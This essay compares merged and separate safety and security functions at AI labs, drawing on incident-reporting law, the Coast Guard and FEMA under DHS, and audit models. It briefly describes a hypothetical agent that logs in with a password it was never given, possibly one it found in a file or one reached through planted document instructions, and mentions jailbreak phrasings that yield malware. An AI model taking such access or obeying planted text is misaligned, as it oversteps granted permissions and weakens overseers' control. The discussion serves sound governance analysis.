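In California, a lab must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack. Labs must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries.

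The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though companies may have trade secrets redacted, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents reported to it. Other labs may learn something from it, but possibly a year late, whereas the pilots of TWA's plane needed a warning within six weeks. The report may also lack the details labs would need to check their own models.

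These laws also do little for an employee who has made a mistake. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's duties are binding, so a company that ignores them breaks Californian law and whistleblower protections apply. Those protections help someone who accuses the company of wrongdoing, but not an engineer who wants to admit that she gave a model the wrong permissions. NASA (2017) makes the same distinction when it describes its own system as one for learning, not whistleblowing.

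Labs can also share incidents voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers both safety and security, and it could spread information much faster than a state's annual report. But members choose what to share and share it privately, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreement works.

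Outside researchers find problems too, and may fear legal trouble if they report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that would pass each report to every company affected. Its definition of a flaw covers both safety and security problems, so a researcher who finds a way past a model's refusals would not have to decide which it was. The centre would be especially useful for flaws that several companies' models share.

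### Could investigators make people less candid?

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents. Curi (2026) first reported the orders for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each order ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

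An engineer who expects government lawyers to read her report may leave things out, or phone a colleague instead of writing anything down. Her company may also send incidents to its own lawyers first, because American law often keeps legal advice confidential. Fewer engineers would then learn what went wrong. Separate reporting systems would not help, because the demands covered both security incidents and safeguards.

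There is no public evidence that this has happened at either company, and the demands are less than two months old. They could also encourage companies to keep better records, since good records let a company show that it noticed a problem and fixed it, and having none looks careless or worse. State law and the EU code also require labs to report some incidents, which is hard to do without written records.

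Aviation offers only indirect evidence. NASA told the government in 2025 that it would lose a significant amount of safety data if reporters lost their protection from penalties. That prediction is plausible, but NASA runs the reporting system. The FAA's compromise may still be a good model for AI. The FAA doesn't use the voluntary report as evidence but can still prove the same violation in other ways, so a company can't shield an incident from investigation by reporting it.

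### A password nobody gave the agent

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab is reading the log of an AI agent that spent the night tidying up code. The agent logged in to a storage server with a password nobody had given it. She realises she probably left the password in a file the agent could read. The agent may have found it and used it to finish its task, as models have done in Anthropic's tests. Or an outsider may have planted instructions in a document the agent was reading.

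If the lab has separate reporting systems, she has to guess which one to use. The table compares both guesses with what would happen if the lab had a single intake desk:

| | She reports an accident | She reports an attack | She calls a single intake desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | She fills in a confidential form and admits her mistake | She phones the security team but doesn't mention her mistake | She phones the desk and admits her mistake |
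| 11 a.m. | Nobody has read the form, and the password still works | Security staff have cancelled the password and saved the logs | The desk has cancelled the password, saved the logs, and told security staff and alignment researchers what happened |
| Friday | Safety staff read the form and tell the people who train the model | Security staff are looking for an intruder, and alignment researchers have heard nothing | Security staff are looking for an intruder while alignment researchers try to reproduce the behaviour |
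| Three weeks later | The lab has routinely deleted the logs, so nobody can rule out an intruder | Security staff close the case, but the lab has already released the model | Both groups compare results, and the desk warns other teams |
| Her protection | Confidentiality, and no punishment for an honest mistake | None, and investigators may suspect her | No punishment for an honest mistake, and only people who need her name get it |

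The separate systems do badly here partly because neither team passes the report to the other. A lab could fix much of this by requiring each team to alert the other within an hour, without creating a shared desk. OpenAI's separate response plans for safety and cybersecurity incidents could work well with such a rule. But the engineer would still have to choose between two sets of promises before she knew what had happened, and she would have a reason to call a possible attack an accident.

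Combining everything that happens after the call too would cause new problems. If security investigators read every report with the name attached, people would probably admit to fewer mistakes. But if the lab followed NASA's practice of destroying the original reports, it could lose the evidence it needed to prosecute an intruder. It makes more sense to give investigators the logs at once and have the desk keep the engineer's account, passing on only what they need.

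The desk should not copy NASA's rule about crimes. When a report describes a crime, NASA forwards it with the reporter's name, even if the reporter only witnessed the crime. Under that rule, the engineer would lose her confidentiality if an outsider turned out to have planted the instructions, even though she had no way of knowing that when she called. Her protection should depend on what she did. If she left the password in the file by accident, the lab should not punish her, no matter who exploited it. If she gave it to the agent on purpose, the promise should not apply, just as the FAA's does not cover deliberate violations.

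At a lab, this promise not to discipline her matters more than hiding her name. NASA can conceal one pilot among 12,000 reports a month, but a lab's logs may show whose file contained the password. The lab also has to tell her that it can't stop a court or the FTC from demanding her report.

The desk could treat an unclear report as a possible attack and downgrade it if investigators find no intruder, much as nuclear plants can retract a report. This will produce false alarms. If the desk received 500 reports a month and a fifth were unclear, security staff would have to check about three a day. To stop urgent cases from waiting behind routine ones, people could phone about anything that might still be happening and use a form for everything else.

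Whoever answers the phone needs the power to cancel a password and save logs at any hour, but should have no say over the reporter's pay or promotion. That person could work in either department, and the departments could stay separate. California would probably not require the lab to report the agent's login to the state unless the agent had also deceived the lab to get around its monitoring. Whether anyone learns from the incident would therefore depend almost entirely on the lab's own reporting system. The lab could test that system with little effort by staging a similar incident and timing how long both security staff and alignment researchers take to hear about it.

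## Does one function crowd out the other after a merger?

Staff who deal with both accidents and attacks have to decide which to work on first. If they almost always choose the same one, that is called priority capture. It can happen without anyone intending it, because people tend to do what their employer notices and rewards. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the September 2001 attacks, is a good place to look for it. In March 2003 the department took over the Coast Guard and the disaster agency FEMA, which both did a great deal of work unrelated to terrorism.

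### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding one task can harm another. In one of its examples, a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they will also spend more time on the basic skills that the tests measure and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

The same could happen to a manager at an AI lab who is responsible for both security and safety. Suppose she puts effort *s* into security and *f* into safety, and what tires her is the total, at a cost of $(s+f)^2/2$. Her employer rewards each unit of security work with 1 and each unit of safety work with 0.6, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether safety work has succeeded. She chooses *s* and *f* to maximise

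$$s + 0.6f - \frac{(s+f)^2}{2}.$$

Moving an hour from safety to security earns her more and is no more tiring, so she does no safety work. She works on security until the added effort of one more unit offsets what it earns her, which happens at *s* = 1.

The employer needs some of both. Suppose its benefit is $10\sqrt{s} + 10\sqrt{f}$, so that the first bit of effort on each task is worth the most. It gets 10 from her choice. If she had split the same effort equally, it would have got

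$$10\sqrt{0.5} + 10\sqrt{0.5} \approx 14.1.$$

The employer loses almost a third of the possible benefit, although the manager works just as hard. Raising the reward for safety to 0.99 would change nothing, since the reward for security would still be slightly higher. Real people don't switch so completely, but the example shows why a small difference in rewards can have a large effect.

Equal rewards would solve the problem if the employer could measure both tasks. If it can't, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it may do best to pay a fixed salary and ask for a sensible split of effort between them. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. If the manager would do 0.8 units on a salary and divide them equally, the employer would get about 12.6, more than it got by rewarding her for results.

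Another solution is to create two jobs. The security manager still does 1 unit of work, and a safety manager paid 0.6 per unit does 0.6 units. The employer now gets 10 from security and about 7.7 from safety. Some of that gain comes from having a second employee, who also has to be paid. But safety now gets some attention even though the reward for it is still lower. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude, under some simplifying assumptions, that each task should belong to one person, and that tasks that are easy to measure should be in a different job from tasks that are hard to measure.

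When security and safety have separate managers, neither gains anything by helping the other, a drawback these figures leave out. For example, compiling a record of which safety tests depend on which software takes time from both managers and probably doesn't count towards either one's targets. Separating the jobs also only moves the competition to the executive who funds both departments, who has to divide money between them and may favour the one whose results are easier to see.

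The model assumes that the two tasks compete for the same effort. If working on one task makes the other easier, as improving logs can, rewarding the first can help both. Capture is more likely when the tasks have little in common, such as guarding an office and finding out why an AI model lies.

### The Coast Guard after September 2001

The US Coast Guard guards ports, but it also rescues people at sea, protects fisheries, maintains buoys and deals with oil spills. Before the 2001 attacks, port security took less than 4% of the hours for which it used its ships, boats and aircraft. GAO's *Relationship between Resources Used and Results Achieved Needs to Be Clearer* (2004) compares the yearly average for the two years before the attacks with fiscal 2003, which ended that September:

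| Programme | Hours a year before the attacks | Hours in fiscal 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port, waterway and coastal security | 19,291 | 254,640 | +1,220% |
| Defence readiness | 6,446 | 39,853 | +518% |
| Stopping undocumented migrants | 29,642 | 53,559 | +81% |
| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | −22% |
| Protecting fisheries | 91,255 | 67,576 | −26% |
| Stopping illegal drugs | 122,694 | 69,268 | −44% |

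Most of the extra port patrols did not come at the expense of other work. The Coast Guard's budget grew by 32% after inflation, and it bought many small boats. Its total hours rose by about 207,000 a year, while port security hours rose by about 235,000. Port security did displace some work in several other programmes, but drug interdiction, which the law also counts as homeland security, lost the most hours.

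Of the eight Coast Guard programmes whose results GAO examined, seven were stable or better, and the figures for the eighth, drug interdiction, were not ready. The Coast Guard saved 84.2% of the mariners it knew to be in distress in fiscal 2001 and 87.7% in fiscal 2003. Collisions and groundings fell from 1,677 to 1,523. The share of fishermen following the rules slipped from 98.6% to 97.1%, still just above the target.

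Coast Guard officials gave several explanations for the fall in rescue hours. They said they had received fewer distress calls and that local police and fire services had taken over some rescues, either of which would make the fall harmless. They also said that boats on security patrol were sometimes already close to an emergency, which is a benefit of having one fleet do both jobs. But GAO found that the Coast Guard could not say with any confidence how much each factor mattered.

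Some of the measures were also weak. Foreign fishing boats apparently entered American waters less often, but a Coast Guard that patrols less will also see fewer of them. A skipped inspection may not cause an accident for years, so two years of stable results can't show that the cuts were safe.

The hours also exclude most of the work on preventing accidents and pollution, which staff largely do without ships or aircraft. Cuéllar (2007) reports in *Running Aground* that the Coast Guard's spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. That is a bigger proportional cut than in search and rescue. The rate of oil and chemical spills still fell by about a third between fiscal 2002 and 2003, according to GAO, although one year's change may be chance.

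Members of Congress had expected this problem. During the debate over the Department of Homeland Security, some senators proposed barring its secretary from significantly changing the Coast Guard's ability to carry out its other missions. The Heritage Foundation's *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard for Success* objected that sorting missions into two categories and protecting one would make it harder for the department's agencies to work together. Section 888 of the final law, the Homeland Security Act of 2002, does protect the other missions, but Cuéllar argues that another clause still gives the secretary enough power to let them decline.

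Each year, the department's inspector general reviewed how the Coast Guard divided its time. One of these reviews, which Cuéllar cites, found that missions other than homeland security took 62% of hours before the attacks. GAO's figures imply about 38% for fiscal 2003. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that homeland security took more hours than the other missions in fiscal 2009, for the eighth year in a row, and that the gap had widened from 10% to 12%. If those are percentage points, the other missions' share was about 44%, which was higher than in fiscal 2003 but still far below the share before the attacks, after six years in the department.

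### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did much worse than the Coast Guard. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and killed more than 1,500 people. Tens of thousands went without basic necessities for days while FEMA struggled to deliver food, water and ice.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his work on industrial accidents, argues in *Using Organizations* (2005) that the government's focus on terrorism weakened FEMA. He says FEMA was a good disaster agency in the 1990s but then lost experienced staff, money and influence. When it joined DHS, it lost its place in the president's cabinet. A separate office took over the grants that help states and cities prepare for emergencies, and three out of four grants went to counterterrorism. In a union survey of 84 employees, 80% said FEMA had become a worse agency, though such a small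 group may not have been typical.

*A Failure of Initiative*, a House of Representatives committee's report on the response to Katrina, gives examples of how the grants worked. Before the storm, New Orleans asked to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats so that its police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Federal officials refused because the money was for preparing for terrorist attacks. Alabama held about 50 emergency exercises a year, and almost all had to involve terrorism.

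The committee also heard the other side from federal officials, who said that cities could buy anything useful in both kinds of emergency. In fiscal 2004 the grants paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, much of it for radio systems. GAO had found that 30 of the 36 main skills the department wanted emergency workers to have would help in either case. This fits the two-task model quite well. Radios serve both purposes, so money for terrorism preparedness also paid for disaster relief, but New Orleans didn't get rescue boats, which are mainly useful in a flood.

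It is less clear that FEMA as a whole was short of money for disasters. Its director, Michael Brown, said that its basic operating budget had shrunk by 14.8% since it joined the department, but he was arguing for more money at the time. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005. On this account, natural disasters lost attention rather than money, as states and cities were busy writing plans for terrorist attacks and neglected their plans for hurricanes. In 2004, officials held a five-day exercise that simulated a storm much like Katrina hitting New Orleans, but FEMA's funding for it ran out before they had worked out how to evacuate people or what to do if communications failed.

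Perrow admits that Katrina may instead have simply been too big for FEMA, which coped reasonably well with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, more than a year after it joined the department. He doubts this explanation because many of the failures came from following rules when common sense called for breaking them. Officials delayed evacuation flights while they looked for security screeners and more than 50 air marshals. Screeners took canned rations away from hungry people in case the cans contained explosives. Those rules existed to stop hijackers, and nobody with authority over both security and rescue suspended them quickly enough.

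### Was FEMA better off on its own?

Many people wanted to make FEMA independent again after Hurricane Katrina, but the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which investigated the disaster, advised against it. Its chairman, Susan Collins, said at a hearing (*National Emergency Management*, 2006) that FEMA had also performed badly when it was independent. After Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in 1992, GAO seriously doubted that the agency could handle a catastrophe. Collins added that planning for an attack and planning for a natural disaster are largely the same, so if FEMA left the Department of Homeland Security, the department would have to create a second agency to do the same job.

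Hurricane Andrew is good evidence that independence doesn't guarantee competence, but Perrow also uses it to argue for priority capture, so it is poor evidence against priority capture. FEMA was created in 1979 by merging more than 100 programmes, including disaster relief and preparation for nuclear war. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put the nuclear work first. FEMA paid for one of the world's most advanced emergency communications networks, but the network was secret and FEMA's disaster staff weren't allowed to use it, so they had to buy walkie-talkies from Radio Shack when Andrew struck.

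The next director, James Lee Witt, shifted the agency's focus to disaster relief. He closed its national security division in 1993, moved more than 100 defence and security staff to other duties, and let disaster teams use communications vehicles previously reserved for national security. FEMA became much better at disaster relief, but the Hoover essay argues that Witt left it poorly prepared for terrorism. FEMA therefore neglected disasters in one decade and terrorism in the next, depending on its leaders' priorities.

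Some senators thought leadership mattered more than where FEMA belonged. Brown had little experience of emergencies when he joined the agency, and George Voinovich said that FEMA had never been equipped for a disaster as large as Katrina. Frank Lautenberg disagreed with the committee's advice and complained that the committee had invited no witnesses who wanted FEMA to be independent.

The senators also argued about the Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department and rescued thousands of people after Katrina. Supporters of the merger said this proved that an agency could do well inside DHS. Lautenberg replied that the Coast Guard had not lost an essential part of its mission, as FEMA had, and that politicians had not used it to find jobs for campaign workers. His objection is persuasive, and it suggests that the effect of a merger depends on whether an agency keeps its main functions.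 The Coast Guard kept its own and entered the department with a law protecting its other missions, while FEMA's preparedness work went to other offices.

In October 2006 Congress gave FEMA similar protection. It made the agency a distinct part of DHS, barred the secretary from reorganising it or taking away its functions and assets, and gave back most of its preparedness work. According to Skinner (2009), then the department's inspector general, FEMA received generally good reviews for its performance in later disasters, although none of those disasters was as destructive as Katrina. He opposed removing FEMA from the department, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Final Word from the President* records the president's later decision to keep it there.

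Skinner also gives some evidence of the merger's benefits. FEMA and the Coast Guard held 13 joint exercises in the four years before they joined DHS and 59 in the four years from 2003. When hurricanes struck in 2008, the department lent FEMA 366 airport security employees to help distribute supplies. Independent agencies could have agreed to do these things too, but they rarely did before 2003.

### Separating the merger from the attacks

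The Coast Guard and FEMA would probably have spent more time on terrorism after September 2001 even if DHS had never existed. The dates help separate the effect of the attacks from that of the merger. Hecker (2003) told Congress in *Comprehensive Blueprint Needed to Balance and Monitor Resource Use and Measure Performance* that the Coast Guard's port security hours reached 91,000 in the last three months of 2001, when it still belonged to the Transportation Department. A year later they had fallen to about 37,000 a quarter, still many times the level before the attacks. Hours spent on drugs and fisheries had been declining since before the attacks.

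The merger therefore didn't cause the initial shift. Port security hours rose again in 2003, averaging about 72,500 a quarter between January and September. But the Iraq war began in the same month as the merger, the country spent more days on high alert than in the previous year, and the Coast Guard was getting new boats. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the merger contributed to this rise.

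Some of FEMA's decline came before both the merger and the September 11 attacks. In February 2001 the Bush administration was already trying to hand more disaster work to private companies, and it announced the end of Project Impact, which had paid to strengthen buildings and move people out of dangerous areas. FEMA might have deteriorated even without the attacks.

The decisions about preparedness grants show the merger's own effect most clearly. In 2003 Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, wanted to move the grants to an office that worked closely with the police. Michael Brown, who led FEMA, warned that this would separate the people who prepare for disasters from the people who respond to them, and Ridge overruled him. The head of an independent agency could have taken his objection to the president, although he might still have lost. The merger gave someone who cared more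 about terrorism the power to take work away from FEMA, even though it did not make FEMA's leaders care less about hurricanes.

There are also signs of a wider shift after the merger. Cuéllar reports that the share of DHS resources going to non-homeland-security missions fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, while the total budget, excluding emergency funding, stayed about the same. The attacks came before both dates, so they can't fully explain the fall. But relabelling could account for some of it, because officials had a good reason to describe as much work as possible as homeland security. GAO, for example, had counted drug interdiction as a non-homeland-security mission until the 2002 law reclassified it.

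The people who design a merger may also want it to change priorities. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that earlier presidents used reorganisations to gain more control over government work, including some that had little to do with the official reason. If that was also true of DHS, the decline of its other missions was partly deliberate and not just a side effect of its structure. Staff who worry about a merger should therefore ask who will be able to reallocate their budget afterwards, and what that person's priorities are.

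### Which side might lose at an AI lab?

At DHS, unlike at the Energy Department's merged office, security gained at the expense of other work. An AI lab could instead neglect security, because many labs have talked about safety much more.

Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in the paper that introduced Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. None of the five uses of "security" refers to AI security. The researchers found that papers introducing language models rarely discuss systematically how an attacker could exploit the model.

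This is weak evidence of how Meta spent its money. Much of the work that the paper calls safety was meant to stop people from misusing the model, which other companies would call security. Companies also describe their defences against theft in other documents, or keep them secret. The paper is also more than three years old and was written before most labs tied their security to what their models can do. The count does show that people who read only about "safety" could easily have missed a class of problems.

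Qi and colleagues describe how either bias could do harm. People focused mainly on attackers may reject a simple filter that would prevent many accidents, because a determined attacker could get past it. Those focused mainly on accidents may test a model only on ordinary questions and never find out what a skilled attacker can make it do.

Funders have sometimes kept safety and security from crowding each other out by giving them separate budgets. The US National Science Foundation's programme for safe machine learning explicitly excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded in a different programme. But a researcher who wanted to study a model that behaves like an intruder, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, might have struggled to fit into either programme.

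Governments have moved towards security since then. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI institute, said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and created a team to study criminal misuse. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

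But the British institute kept working on misalignment. In July 2025, five months after its name change, it launched a fund for research on the subject. It did drop work on social harms, which many people also consider part of AI safety. So a body with "security" in its name may still work on unintended harms, and finding out what it has neglected requires looking at its individual projects.

Figures for how labs divide their staff or computing power would be more useful than names and word counts, but labs publish few such figures. The best-known is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed and that OpenAI had put products ahead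 of safety. OpenAI then broke up the team.

In that case, by Leike's account, safety lost to products rather than to security. A lab's security staff may also compete with products, since strict controls on the weights slow down the people who build new models. A merger could even help both safety and security if one senior executive can argue for their funding more effectively than two junior ones. It would be more dangerous if that executive had a fixed budget and strongly preferred one field.

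A lab could check whether one function is crowding out another by keeping records like the Coast Guard's. Each year it would list the staff hours and computing power it used to prevent theft, misuse and misalignment, alongside results such as how often outside testers got past each set of defences. Either measure alone could mislead. In Coast Guard search and rescue, fewer hours did not mean fewer lives saved, and a lab that stops looking for misaligned behaviour will find less of it.

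## Which ways of organising the two functions are available to a lab?

Records of hours and results can show that one function is crowding out the other, but somebody needs the power to correct it. Who that is depends on the lab's reporting lines. There is little research to guide the choice. Even a survey of unsolved problems in managing AI risk, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, leaves out governance to keep its scope manageable. These four designs cover the main options:

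| Design | Who reports to whom | Who breaks a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Single office | All safety and security staff report to one head, who reports to the chief executive | The head of the office |
| Joint review | A safety chief and a security chief each report to the chief executive, and both must approve any change on an agreed list | The chief executive |
| Shared board committee | Two chiefs run separate offices, and a committee of directors sets each office's budget and hears from both | The committee, or its chair between meetings |
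| Separate audit | One head runs safety and security operations, and an audit office reports to the board | The head of operations, though auditors can take objections to the board |

Real labs mix these. OpenAI has a board committee for both functions, for example, but also an advisory group below it.

### If the person in charge is biased or overloaded

A single office settles disputes between security and safety staff quickly because both have the same boss. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) advises companies not to split ultimate responsibility for AI risks between executives, because splitting it can dilute it. He was writing about executives in charge of research and products, so the advice applies to heads of safety and security only by analogy.

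The executive in charge also has to be one person. Under the framework of the Emirati company G42, a board of four officials oversees its most capable models and could split two against two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 only 25% on whether it has an executive risk officer.

If the head of a single office favours security, the chief executive may receive one recommendation and never learn that the safety staff disagreed. A lab can easily reduce this danger by letting staff attach a written objection to any recommendation. Overload is harder to fix because the same person must settle every dispute.

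With a joint review, a harmful change has to get past two people. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve a harmful change is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04,$$

and the chance that at least one rejects a harmless change is

$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.9) = 0.19 .$$

The second reviewer cuts the share of harmful changes that get through from 20% to 4%, but almost doubles the share of harmless changes that the lab delays. These invented figures overstate the benefit of joint review, because a safety specialist may not recognise a security problem at all. A single office could also require two approvals, so the benefit doesn't depend on having two departments.

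The bigger difference is that appeals in a joint review go to the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. A chief executive biased towards launching could overrule both functions in turn. If the lab makes 300 listed changes a week and the chiefs of the two functions disagree about 2% of them, the chief executive has to settle six disputes a week. If the decisions come slowly, staff will be tempted to describe changes in ways that keep them off the list.

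A shared board committee takes that decision away from the person most responsible for sales. Separate budgets protect each function for at least a year, much as Congress protected the Coast Guard's other missions. But they make it harder to move money when a new threat appears. A committee of mostly security experts could still cut the safety budget at the next review.

Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most directors work part time and rely on what executives tell them. A board committee that meets every three months can't settle an urgent dispute in time, so its chair or the chief executive will decide, and the other directors will find out afterwards.

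### Three lines of defence

The separate audit design borrows from a model that many banks and other large companies use. It divides responsibility for risk into three "lines":

1. The first line builds and sells the product and manages the risks of doing so. At a lab this means researchers, engineers and their managers.
2. The second line consists of specialists, such as risk managers and lawyers, who help the first line and challenge its decisions.
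3. The third line is internal audit, a team that is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly separates the people who make decisions about risk from the people who verify how those decisions are made.

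Each of the three lines covers both safety and security. An engineer who controls access to the weights and a researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests both belong to the first line. A lab could therefore adopt the three lines model with one department for safety and security or with two. Schuett's auditors would cover both fields in either case. They could examine tests of a model's capabilities, hire outsiders to look for security holes, and check whether the lab follows its safety framework.

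The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. A survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, the study was small and measured only perceptions, and none of the companies was an AI lab.

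Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, according to Schuett. A board with a captured audit office may be worse off than one with none, because it will trust reports it would otherwise have questioned.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) develop Schuett's proposal in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance, and explain what each would miss. Testing a model's refusals doesn't reveal whether someone could steal its weights. A governance audit can find every committee in order even though the controls are failing. The credit-reporting company Equifax, for example, had written policies for handling security incidents but left known flaws unpatched before a major breach in 2017. These gaps are a good argument for having the same auditors examine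 both safety and security, even if different departments run them.

Auditors can also fall behind new models. Companies in other industries typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit could be three models out of date before the next audit. Quicker, narrower reviews take six to eight weeks.

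Outside auditors are harder for managers to influence, though the company usually pays them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, as well as social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They define four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. They expect that some auditing organisations will lack the expertise to cover all these areas and will have to form consortia. A lab may have similar difficulty finding one executive who can judge both security and safety.

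### How overseers fail in other industries

The best evidence about weak or overloaded overseers comes from outside AI. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American schemes for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that schemes worked less well if any of four things was weak: leadership and resources, the security requirements, checks on compliance, or the means of enforcement.

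Three US examples illustrate weaknesses in the possible designs for a lab. A federal programme that approves cloud services was so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones, and a lab's staff might similarly bypass a slow joint review. The office that enforces privacy rules for health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose sharply, and an audit office at a growing lab could also end up with too few staff for its workload. The industry body that set reliability standards for the electricity grid could not force companies to follow them until Congress gave it that power in 2005. An audit office that can only write reports would likewise be unable to force changes if the board ignored its reports.

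These comparisons are only analogies, because the RAND study is about outside bodies that oversee many companies. It also doesn't recommend one scheme for AI. It sets out four options:

- a law with inspections and penalties, enforced by a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department
- security approval for developers that sell to the federal government
- certification run by the industry
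- voluntary cooperation with the government

Mitch and colleagues think the law would achieve the most security and impose the highest costs, and that it may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe. They had too little public data to tell which existing scheme had produced the best security.

### Three decisions

Suppose a lab has to make three decisions in the same month:

- **Access.** Outside testers want two weeks with an unreleased model, including its internal workings and a version that never refuses. Safety staff want the tests, but security staff fear a leak.
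- **Halt.** At 2 a.m. an alarm suggests that someone is copying the weights of a model that customers are using. Disconnecting the servers would stop the copying, but also the service.
- **Publication.** Researchers find a way of phrasing requests that gets several companies' models to help write malware. Other labs need the details to fix their models, and criminals could use them.

The results in the table are predictions based on who has which powers, since no lab seems to have published records that could test them.

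| Design | Access | Halt | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single office | The head decides within a day, and may refuse if security matters more to them | The head halts the service after one phone call | The head decides, and nobody of equal rank can object |
| Joint review | The testers wait until both chiefs agree | Someone has to reach both chiefs | The lab publishes nothing until both chiefs agree |
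| Shared board committee | The chiefs negotiate, but directors can insist on the tests | The chiefs act and the committee hears later | Directors read the full result and decide how much to release |
| Separate audit | The head of operations may refuse, but auditors can hire testers themselves | The head halts the service, and auditors review the decision later | The head decides, and auditors tell the board about results withheld without good reason |

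A joint review is the design most likely to deny the testers access to the model, because one chief's refusal is enough. A lab with a separate audit office is more likely to grant it, as long as the board has authorised its auditors to share the model.

A lab can give an outside team partial access to sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise what is too sensitive to share. Gomez and colleagues describe a more limited arrangement, in which METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. This kept Anthropic's secrets safer but left METR more dependent on the company's word. Two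 chiefs who need each other's approval have more reason to look for such compromises than a single head who cares mostly about one function.

If two chiefs must both approve something, the one who prefers to do nothing has the advantage. This will usually be the security chief when the decision is about access or publication, but it may be the safety chief when the lab is launching a new model. A lab can change this by choosing what happens when they can't agree. For instance, testers could automatically get supervised access at the lab's offices after ten days unless the chief executive objects in writing.

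The decision to halt the service should differ between the four designs only in speed. Copying one terabyte of weights at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. A single head who acts within ten minutes stops the thief after 7.5% of the file. If it takes three hours to reach both chiefs, the thief gets everything. All four designs can avoid this delay by letting whoever is on duty halt the service for a few hours without asking anyone. Limiting outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the copying to about nine days, which would give even a committee time to meet.

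Restarting the service is a harder decision than halting it. Security staff have to establish that the intruder has gone, and safety staff have to check that nobody has altered the model. Requiring both to approve makes sense here, because a restart is less urgent than a halt.

The person who breaks a deadlock over publication may have a conflict of interest. A chief executive has a reason to call a weakness in the company's own model too dangerous to publish. Directors share some of that interest, but less of their own work is at stake. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the board the full version of an audit report and the public a redacted one, and a lab could do the same with its own test results. A separate audit office would mainly improve the records. If it found that the lab had withheld 30 results in a year and recorded a reason for only ten, the board could ask about the other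 20.

### How size affects the choice

A small lab may not have enough people for separate safety and security offices. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Two desks would need about ten. A lab with 12 specialists would have only about two left for everything else, so the two functions would have to share a desk or have people on call at home.

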